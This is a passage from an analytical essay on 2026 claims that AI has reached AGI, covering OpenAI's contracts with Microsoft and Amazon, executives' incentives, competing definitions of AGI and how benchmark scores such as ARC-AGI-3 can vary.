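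Since April, the date of a declaration has not affected either company's contractual rights, at least under the terms they have published. This makes OpenAI's later statements somewhat easier to believe, although OpenAI had other reasons to talk about AGI, one of which may have been worth $35 billion.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and several outlets reported that part of the money depended on AGI. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Amazon would pay $15 billion at the end of March. It would have to pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. Amazon could also choose to pay that sum at any time, and the obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

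The filing does not disclose the milestones. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that the companies blacked out the definition of the event that would require Amazon to pay within five business days. Reports that the event was AGI therefore come from journalists' sources. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* says The Information reported in February that the conditions "could" include a listing or AGI. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites a firmer Financial Times report that AGI was the milestone.

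Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the deal had no AGI trigger. His remark describes the Microsoft arrangement, in which AGI would have ended a partner's rights. It is compatible with the reports of an AGI condition, because a deal that makes a partner pay more when AGI arrives does not stop at that point. The listing condition is certain. The AGI condition is plausible, but only someone who has read the unredacted agreement could confirm it.

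PYMNTS reports that Amazon paid anyway, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, as a filing on 31 July showed. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain the timing. The payment does not show that OpenAI had secretly met the reported AGI condition, because Amazon had the right to pay whenever it liked. According to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relays the Financial Times, neither trigger had occurred. A more ordinary explanation is that Amazon agreed to pay the full sum after the April deal with Microsoft had cleared the way for Amazon's own cloud business to serve OpenAI.

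OpenAI had received all of Amazon's money about a month before it launched Astra, so this investment cannot explain why Brockman talked about AGI in September. A declaration made between February and July would have deserved more suspicion.

### Valuation, listing, chips and staff

Most of the rewards for talking about AGI are less direct than a contract payment. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion at the time of Amazon's last payment, according to 张, while still losing money. Investors at that price are paying for what they expect the company to build, and the belief that it has built AGI, or soon will, supports the price. A stock market listing would add to the incentive, because the company and its early shareholders would be selling shares to a much wider public.

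Companies are more careful about AGI in their official filings than their executives are in interviews. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) counted 29 companies that had used AGI-related language in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission since January 2023. Of these, 14 presented AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk. Of 515 large listed companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used AGI-related language. Nvidia's report therefore did not, though it came out before Huang's statements that year. The legal risk of misleading investors may explain some of the contrast. AGI may also not be a useful term for describing this year's business.

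Huang's interest is the easiest to see. Nvidia sells chips for training and running AI, and Roytburg reports that its quarterly revenue had just reached $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier. If customers believe that Nvidia's chips have made AGI possible, they have a reason to order more. After the September post, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, but the same is true of nearly anything a chief executive says about a product.

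Recruitment is probably a motive too, since many researchers want to work where the most important systems are built. It is hard to say how much the word "AGI" adds to a strong model's appeal. Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, told Roytburg that Astra had made OpenAI's model the best available for the first time in about a year, and that alone would help with hiring.

### What a declaration can cost

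In its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter suggests, as a typical condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This promise applies when a rival is close to building AGI, though people sometimes treat it as a drawback of declaring AGI. If OpenAI announced that it had built AGI itself, no rival could get there first, and the promise would no longer apply. Read literally, the Charter therefore gives OpenAI a reason to claim AGI early and to play down its competitors' progress.

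A loose definition of AGI creates a different difficulty, because rivals may meet it too. In his interview with Stratechery, Brockman suggested that the model before Astra might already have crossed most people's threshold for AGI. If Luria is right that other companies had the better models for most of the preceding year, then by that standard a rival was at or very near AGI while OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI could answer that the rival was not safety-conscious enough or had not yet crossed the threshold. The Charter leaves those judgements to OpenAI, so the promise is unlikely to constrain it much unless it chooses to keep it.

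Declaring that a model has reached a safety threshold can place more demands on a company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each requires. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI judged Astra to be the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

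This is also a self-defined milestone, because OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided that Astra had met it. But the incentives are quite different from those for declaring AGI. Reaching "Critical" brings extra work, delay and limits on what the company can sell, so a company that wanted to cheat would be tempted to test too gently or to conclude that the model fell just short. Other things being equal, an admission that a model has crossed such a line is therefore more believable than a claim that it has reached AGI.

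However, a warning that a model is dangerously good at breaking into computers is also an advertisement for its ability. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and the 2025 version allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The threshold concerns only one kind of skill. A model could be critically dangerous in cybersecurity and still be poor at much of what people do, so Astra's rating is not evidence that it is AGI.

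A declaration may also attract regulation. A company that says it has built a machine that matches people at most work will find it harder to argue that existing software rules are enough, and it may alarm workers who expect to lose their jobs. OpenAI already faced some hostility, and the podcast on which Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" was partly about the backlash against AI. These drawbacks are spread out, since legislators may take years to act and new rules would also apply to competitors, while the company making the claim gets headlines at once.

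Customers can also test a claim for themselves. Halperin told Roytburg about asking GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but Halperin had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". One anecdote about an older model is weak evidence about Astra, but it helps explain why a company might let its executives speak of an "AGI era" without formally declaring AGI. The looser phrase brings much of the publicity and is harder to hold against the company when a product disappoints.

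### How shares moved after Huang's statements

Nvidia's shares fell after both of Huang's statements for which Roytburg gives a figure, though one might expect them to rise if investors believed Huang. They lost 0.3% after the podcast in March and 2% on 8 September, the first day of trading after the post that declared AGI. That day CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%.

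Roytburg suggests that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced in AGI. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and there are several others. Luria thinks Nvidia has become so large that traders sell its shares to buy shares in companies more exposed to OpenAI's success. If he is right, Nvidia's fall and CoreWeave's rise were both reactions to the same good news.

OpenAI launched Astra on Thursday 3 September, Huang posted on Sunday, and American markets were closed on Monday for a public holiday. By Tuesday, investors were reacting to several days of news, including early opinions of the model. A fall of 0.3% is also well within the ordinary daily movement of a technology share. A proper study would compare Nvidia with similar companies over the same hours and would need far more than two statements.

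Even a clean result would reflect expected profits more than the truth of the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so their shares did not trade on the stock market, and Halperin argues that share prices reflect too many things at once to be a good gauge of AGI. He prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The fall in share price also does not show that Huang had nothing to gain, because he may have been seeking next year's orders.

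### Whether the clause had kept executives quiet

OpenAI's executives spoke more freely about AGI in the summer and autumn of 2026 than they had a year or two before. The clause may have restrained them until its removal in April. Brockman's answer at the Astra briefing offers some support for this explanation, since he brought up the end of the contractual trigger when a reporter asked about a formal declaration.

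While the clause was in force, a careless remark about AGI could have started a dispute with the company that supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, so lawyers would presumably have advised executives to avoid the subject.

Reuters reports, however, that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, when the October terms applied and a verified declaration would have ended the revenue share. He added that people had not really noticed and that it had not changed the world much. This claim was stronger than most he made after April. OpenAI also stood to gain under the clause from reaching AGI, so its executives had a motive to talk up their progress as well as a reason for caution.

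Other things changed over the same months. The models improved a great deal, which would have led to bolder talk under any contract. Musk's lawsuit against Altman and Brockman went to trial in the spring, and people usually choose their words carefully before a trial. For comparison, Huang, whom the clause did not bind, was already claiming in March, a month before the companies dropped the clause, that AGI had arrived.

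The clause may still have affected formal declarations, as opposed to podcast remarks. OpenAI had not made a formal declaration by early December 2026, seven months after the clause ended. If only the contract had been holding it back, a declaration should have followed. But the new terms had also removed the financial reward for making one. The record is consistent with a small restraining effect or none, and settling the question would probably require internal emails.

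### Why a motive is only a reason to check

A speaker's motive affects how much a statement should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system meets a particular definition of AGI, and an expert with nothing at stake says it does. If the expert would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise the estimate to about 69%.

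Now suppose the speaker is an executive who profits from the claim, and who would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The same words should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to only about 27%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A strong motive makes a statement less informative, and if the speaker would make the claim whether or not it were true, the estimate should stay at 20%. It should not fall below that, because an interested party's support for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false.

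Doubters can have motives too. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Nadella dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" in February 2025, when Microsoft stood to lose its rights if OpenAI declared one. His objection is good regardless of what Microsoft stood to lose. Anyone who rejected Altman's optimism because of the contract would have had to reject Nadella's scepticism for the same reason, and would have learned nothing about OpenAI's models.

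## Checking the definition

The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI before anyone tests it. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Aguilera Briones recalls that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. In 2024 Elon Musk claimed in court filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two later versions had already achieved a form of AGI, according to Fletcher and Khan. In October 2025 another group of researchers scored GPT-4 at 27 out of 100. All these verdicts are compatible with the same facts about the model, so a score means little unless the reader knows the definition behind it.

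### What OpenAI's Charter leaves open

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work or autonomy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but did not define the term. The Charter's wording is the most precise of the three, but whoever applies it must still decide how to interpret nearly every phrase.

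"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much independence a system needs. It could mean working for an hour or a month before a person steps in, and setting its own goals or only pursuing the ones people give it. Aguilera Briones notes that the Charter names autonomy but states no condition that a judge could verify. Still, any natural reading would exclude a chatbot that gives expert answers but needs a person to ask every question and put every answer to use.

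The word "systems" is plural, so it is unclear whether one system has to do everything. A company might cover a great deal of paid work with one model for programming, another for accounting and a third for driving, although none of the three would be general.

"Outperform humans" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Suppose a translation program makes slightly more mistakes than a professional but costs a thousandth as much. Many customers would choose it, though it outperforms the professional only on cost and not on quality. The phrase also doesn't specify which people the system has to beat, or whether those people may use AI tools themselves.

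The Charter does not say whether "most" should be counted by jobs or by pay, and the choice can change the result. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 carers and cleaners earn $30,000 a year each and 40 office workers earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office workers and none of the others covers 40% of the jobs but 69% of the pay. Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test avoids this ambiguity by weighting jobs by money.

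"Economically valuable work" includes a lot of physical labour, which a program without a robot body can't do. It leaves out unpaid work such as caring for one's own children. It also doesn't specify the date at which work is valued, although the value of a task changes once machines can do it. If AI takes over bookkeeping and the price collapses, bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of all valuable work, while the bookkeepers move to jobs that machines do badly. Automating a task could therefore move a system further from the threshold. Some forecasters avoid this by asking whether AI could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. Aguilera Briones points out that they also ask whether automation is feasible, not whether employers have adopted it.

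The most serious criticism of the Charter's wording rests on the difference between feasibility and adoption. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that outperforming people at most work is a fact about the world and not about an AI system. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Society won't and shouldn't allow that, so the AI could not do the whole job, however capable it was. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "category error" to look for this property by testing a system alone in a laboratory.

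The critics are right about jobs that depend on permission or trust. For other jobs the criticism is less damaging, because employers could test a system on a fair sample of real work and report how often it outperformed their staff. The trial would be slow and expensive, but it would provide evidence about the system.

Together, these choices allow very different readings of the Charter's eleven-word definition. On a lenient reading, OpenAI would meet it with a group of products that, with some supervision, do tasks accounting for more than half of all pay more cheaply than typical office workers. On a strict reading, OpenAI would need a single system that works unsupervised and does better than skilled people in most occupations, including plumbing.

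### What each kind of definition counts

Aguilera Briones sorts published definitions of AGI by the kind of achievement they require. The simplest definitions are based on performance and require a system to match or beat people at a range of cognitive tasks. Google's definition, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", is one example. The usual weakness of these definitions is that the claimant can pick the tasks.

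Economic definitions set a threshold for the share of human work a system could replace, such as more than half. The Charter's definition is of this kind, and so, more loosely, is the $100 billion profit test that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on. No one has measured that share for a real system, so people have used economic definitions to make forecasts but not to judge whether a system qualifies. These definitions do concern something the public cares about. But a machine can replace a worker because it costs less, even if it doesn't match the worker's mental abilities.

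*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is depth, or how well a system performs compared with people. The other is breadth, which is either narrow or general. The levels of depth, as set out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), are as follows:

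| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it across most tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it was superb at Go and could do nothing else. On this scale, the leading language models of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI". *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI" and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

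The name of the first level is easy to misuse. A company whose chatbot did slightly better than an unskilled person across many tasks could truthfully announce that it counts as a kind of AGI on Google DeepMind's scale. Aguilera Briones notes that Morris and colleagues reserve the usual meaning of AGI for the "Competent" level. A reader who hears that a system is "on the AGI scale" should ask which level it reached.

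Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests for the grid would need but did not supply one, so someone still has to choose the tasks. *Defining AI Agents* also reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the grid treats generality as yes-or-no. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The objection is a good one, since a program that handles three kinds of work is neither narrow like AlphaGo nor general like a person.

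*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human intelligence that grew out of decades of research into which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The test covers ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and memory, each worth 10 points out of 100.

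GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for two of the ten abilities and zero for storing long-term memories. Researchers call this mix of very strong and weak abilities a jagged profile. These scores don't measure the models of late 2026.

The main strength of this definition is that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted its list of abilities from a theory of human intelligence instead of inventing one to suit a particular AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the list with one standard version of that theory, which has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory, such as touch and smell, because they wanted to measure a digital mind. That choice is reasonable, but if all 16 abilities counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on the missing six, its score would fall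 from 57% to about 36%.

A test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Someone who repeats a long list of numbers must have held them in memory, while a language model may still have the list in its input and only need to copy it. Aguilera Briones gives the ten-ability score high marks for repeatability but, because of this problem, treats its validity for machines as an open question.

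In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, rejecting the idea of counting what it can already do. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game, and one plays well after five hands and the other after five thousand. They may end up equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent. Developers can make a system skilled by training it on enormous amounts of data, as Fletcher and Khan explain, so a high score on familiar tasks is little evidence of how it would cope with an unfamiliar one.

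Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply the definition by measuring the share of puzzles a machine solves. The puzzles are easy for people and meant to be new to the machine. The results have already supported opposite headlines. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, above a human mark of 85%, and Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib concluded that the question was no longer whether AGI would arrive. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which used a harder second version, scored 24%. Critics reply that a system could do poorly on one family of puzzles and still be generally intelligent, or do very well on them without being generally intelligent.

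### How the choice of average can decide the result

A definition that covers several abilities also needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the threshold for AGI is 75%, and a new system scores 90% on eight abilities, 50% on the ninth and 5% on the tenth. Its average is 77.5%, so it qualifies if the rule is to average the scores, but not if every ability must reach 75%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Threshold of 75% |
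|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (8 × 90 + 50 + 5) ÷ 10 | 77.5% | Met |
| Geometric mean | Tenth root of 0.9⁸ × 0.5 × 0.05 | About 64% | Missed |
| Minimum | The lowest of the ten scores | 5% | Missed |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores, so each point gained on one ability offsets a point lost on another. The geometric mean multiplies them, so a single very low score pulls the whole result down. The minimum counts only the weakest ability. A fourth rule would require most abilities to reach 75%, and this system would also pass it, because eight of its ten abilities do.

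The choice of mean also affects which improvements raise the score most. Under the arithmetic mean, the company gains more by improving its strengths. Raising its eight strong abilities from 90% to 100% brings the score to 85.5%, while raising only its weakest ability from 5% to 50% brings it to 82%. Under the geometric mean, the company gains more by improving its weakest ability, because the same two changes bring the score to 69% and 80% respectively.

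Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, which amounts to an arithmetic mean. With a geometric mean, GPT-5 would have scored zero instead of 57%, because one of its ten scores was zero. That is probably too harsh, as it would make GPT-5 no better than GPT-4, which had four zeros. The choice of mean should depend on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Someone who wants help with programming may not care that a system can't follow speech, but an office manager who forgets everything overnight is hard to employ even if they are good at mathematics.

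The choice of average doesn't matter if the definition requires full marks in every ability, because all these averages equal 100% only when every score does. It does matter if someone proposes a lower threshold or reports a system's partial progress. If a company publishes only its average, readers have to accept its averaging method as well as its scores, whereas they can calculate the average themselves if it publishes the separate scores.

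### One claim judged by five kinds of definition

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones published DAF-AGI, a framework for comparing definitions of AGI. Its test case was the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. No single person made the claim in those words. Aguilera Briones reconstructed it from arguments that circulated between 2023 and 2025, and judged it on the evidence of that time.

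| What the definition counts | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can certify the claim | It follows if judges accept the chosen tasks as broad enough and the system does beat people at them |
| Economic substitution | Undecided | No evidence that AI could replace workers across the economy |
| Levels of AGI | Does not certify | The systems rated only "Emerging" |
| Ten-ability score | Does not certify | Serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
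| Skill acquisition | Does not certify | Low scores on unfamiliar puzzles |

Aguilera Briones also considered the view that no shared definition of AGI is possible. People who hold this view decline to give a verdict.

The claim is persuasive partly because of the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they compare the machine with the adult across the whole range of abilities, while the claim's supporters compare them one task at a time, on tasks they have picked. A listener who hears that AI beats an educated adult may easily assume that it does so across the whole range, including at remembering what happened last week.

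DAF-AGI also rates each kind of definition as high, partial or low on five points: whether it provides a workable test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the comparison group, and stays stable over time. The Charter received "partial" on all five. The performance definition did worst, with "partial" for its test and "low" for everything else. The ten-ability score and Chollet's definition did best, each with three "highs" and two "partials".

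These ratings need some caution, since Aguilera Briones worked alone and no one has checked whether independent raters would agree. The comparison also puts the performance definition at a disadvantage. The other four rows rest on texts by named people or organisations, while Aguilera Briones assembled this one from recurring phrases, and a composite of vague statements was likely to be rated poorly for vagueness. A company that published a fixed list of tasks and a pass mark in advance would deserve a better rating.

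The split verdict is more secure than the ratings, because readers can check it by applying each definition themselves. Someone who believes the claim could answer that the stricter definitions are too strict. If a machine already does most of the work educated adults are paid to do, withholding the label because it is bad at contrived puzzles may seem perverse. Aguilera Briones accepts that this answer has force. But it is an argument about which definition people should use, and its supporters should make it openly.

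### The dispute over moving goalposts

Sceptics about AGI also choose their definitions, and can change them when they dislike a result. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that AI with human-level general intelligence already exists, and that people who deny this require more of machines than of other people.

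Their argument starts from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes much of the comment, reports that they accept there is no sharp test and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think people can still recognise clear cases, for example that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

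They then set aside requirements that no individual person meets. Johnson, describing the comment for the University of California, lists these as perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking, and superintelligence. That leaves breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning real competence in them. People infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without examining anyone's brain, so Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

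They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation at the level of a Turing test; expert work, such as gold-medal performance in an academic olympiad and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They conclude that the leading language models already met the first two tiers, and that most people get credit for general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

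Much of the comment answers objections. Language models confidently make things up, but people also have false memories and biases. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him any less intelligent. Models rarely act until someone gives them a task, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.

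Chen and colleagues make a fair point about double standards. A critic who says a machine cannot be generally intelligent because it sometimes makes mistakes is applying a standard that no human meets. Their comment also avoids a common confusion by treating profitability and efficiency as possible results of intelligence rather than part of its definition.

The most telling reply here is Daniel Story's comment on the Daily Nous article. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence through the tasks humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, they dismiss the requirement as "an anthropocentric bias". Story points out that their own definition was already anthropocentric. They could answer that controlling one's muscles is not a cognitive task, but they would then have to explain which tasks count and why. Another commenter, Will Conner, noticed a similar slip in their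 replies to critics. A disembodied alien on the radio might well be intelligent, but that doesn't settle whether it has *general* intelligence, which is what Chen and colleagues set out to show.

In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the older objection that a table listing a good answer to every possible question would pass any typed test without being intelligent. So how a system produces its answers matters, and it is reasonable to treat the same behaviour as better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a computer. Maudlin compares this with buying fruit, where a quick look is enough until the buyer learns that someone has been making convincing fakes.

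Maudlin's argument is a good reason not to infer a mind from a score, but it is less relevant to a company's claim about what its system can do. If the table answered every question well, an employer could still use it to replace many people. Readers should therefore ask whether a claim concerns ability or understanding, since a definition of AGI based on ability does not need to settle whether the system understands.

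Another disagreement comes from the choice of definition, so more test results would not resolve it. Critics object that a child learns a language from far fewer examples than a language model needs. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who takes ten years to master chess is just as good a player as someone who takes one. That fully answers the objection if intelligence is defined by performance, but it concedes the critics' point under Chollet's definition, by which the faster learner is more intelligent.

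In the fullest published reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that the people announcing AGI are the ones who have redefined it. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. They argue that success on well-known tests is not enough to show this ability, because developers can train for the tests and because similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen, and no one takes this as a sign of general intelligence.

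They also describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. This study is more useful than the pigeon example because it identifies a difference that could matter in practice. A newspaper that replaced its fact-checkers with such a model might not notice the problem until it had to check a claim with little evidence.

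Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticise definitions that measure AGI by its economic effects, but then cite small economic effects as evidence that AGI has not arrived. Slow adoption would produce the same small effects as a lack of flexibility. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down AI's early successes with open mathematical problems, arguing that AI was mostly recombining known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. That argument soon became harder to defend, because by September 2026 OpenAI's system had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

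The "original" standard is also hard to apply. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's expected success over every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. No one can calculate it exactly. It supports the complaint that breadth and novelty used to be central to the idea of AGI, but it can't show that a system falls short, because it measures degrees of intelligence without setting a pass mark.

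Gary Marcus, the reply's third author, has faced accusations of moving the goalposts more often than most. Benjamin Todd gives examples in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025). In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy problems that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not solve, and called the failures a sign that it was time to consider different approaches. By Todd's account, GPT-3 could later solve most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those about a year later. Todd adds that in early 2025 Marcus tested the free version of ChatGPT and then criticised limitations that AI had already overcome.

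This record is strong evidence against the prediction that developers would need a different approach to solve such problems, but it does not show that GPT-2 or GPT-3 was AGI. A list of failures can be good evidence that a system is not yet general, but solving everything on the list does not prove that it is. A sceptic who produces a new list for each model is moving the goalposts only if the earlier list was supposed to be the threshold.

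For that reason, it helps to ask sceptics as well as companies for a dated definition and a dated threshold. Marcus supplied something close to this when he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others. If a later system scored full marks on all of the paper's ten abilities, he could still question the tests, but it would be fair to quote the definition back to him.

Changing a test is also sometimes right. When systems learned to beat the first version of ARC-AGI, its designers built a harder one. Aguilera Briones notes that they announced the new version publicly, gave their reasons and applied it to future results. The drawback is that scores on the two versions are not comparable. A sceptic who drops a threshold without explanation, and only after a system has met it, is doing what critics accuse companies of doing when they lower one.

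### The case against treating AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor would stop looking for a threshold. They published their essay in May 2025, soon after the release of o3, when several prominent commentators were calling that model AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this "isn't crazy", because a much more competent future system built like o3 could plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. It might even play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. They took this as a sign that the AGI label is not very informative.

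They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because everyone could see that it had worked and it quickly affected the war and world politics. In their view, AGI has neither property. No particular level of ability stands out as decisive, and a new technology changes the economy only as businesses adopt it, which took decades for electricity and computers. They therefore consider a company's declaration that it has built AGI "not an actionable event" for businesses, developers or governments.

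They explain the long-running arguments over definitions in the same way. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system, and a system's properties are only weakly linked to its effects. No one can apply a definition based on effects, such as the Charter's, until years after the system's release. A definition based on the system's inner workings needs evidence that is very hard to get. If the definition is based on behaviour in tests, developers will train for the tests. They conclude that people can only decide in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

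Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do, for example by giving it a bank account or control of a laboratory. An AI could become much more capable without becoming more powerful, so they do not expect humans to lose control when AI crosses some threshold of ability. This part of their argument depends on companies supervising AI adequately. They expect commercial interests and regulation to encourage this, but they could be wrong about how people will behave.

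Narayanan and Kapoor identify a possible exception. If AI could improve its own design without much human help, progress might speed up abruptly, and they recommend early warning systems for this. A reader who commented on AI Snake Oil thought the exception undermined the whole argument, because a system as good at building AI as its makers would be the kind of threshold with sudden effects that Narayanan and Kapoor deny exists. They reply that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability. A system could meet the Charter's definition and be far from improving itself, or could improve itself without meeting the definition. This reply preserves their point about AGI but weakens their broader claim that no single threshold matters.

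*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expresses much greater alarm about the technology, but it also finds "no clear finish line" for AGI, because different abilities arrive at different times. It singles out three abilities that would matter a great deal on their own: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human involvement. It adds that an AI could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes.

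*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* raises a different objection. It draws on an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where company heads could leave most big decisions to AI. Such a system would be very close to AGI by most definitions, so Narayanan's "normal" future seems to include what the essay tells people not to wait for. The objection is stronger against the word "normal" than against the argument about milestones, because Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that AI could become that capable, only that there would be an important day when it did.

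A gradual change can still produce a large difference. Children and adults differ even though no one becomes an adult on a particular day, and the law picks a birthday because it needs a date. Chen and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that general intelligence has no sharp boundary. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI has nevertheless reached general intelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the point of crossing isn't worth looking for. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't prove either conclusion.

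Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration has no consequences for businesses was also too strong when they made it. In May 2025, Microsoft could still have lost valuable rights under the AGI clause if OpenAI had declared AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that those consequences came from the contract and not from anything the technology would suddenly do. But anyone deciding how to respond to an announcement needs to consider both contracts and the technology.

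Their advice is more persuasive as a guide to planning. A hospital or a ministry would learn very little about what to do next from hearing that a system is AGI. Sarma and colleagues, who do use the term, recommend tying decisions to observable events, such as AI completing multi-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are narrower than AGI and easier to act on. But someone still has to choose the projects, decide what counts as help and define "substantially", so a company could set these milestones to suit itself too.

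## Checking the benchmark result

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and 99.9% on the same games when testers ran it with different software. Several companies cited ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, and its name makes a high score look like evidence of AGI. It is a good example of what can affect a score because its makers publish a lot of detail about their testing.

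### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that come without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. It is the third in a series that François Chollet began to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. They have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

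*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, explains how the designers tried to keep prior knowledge from helping. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Pressing buttons at random may win a first level but should almost never win a later one.

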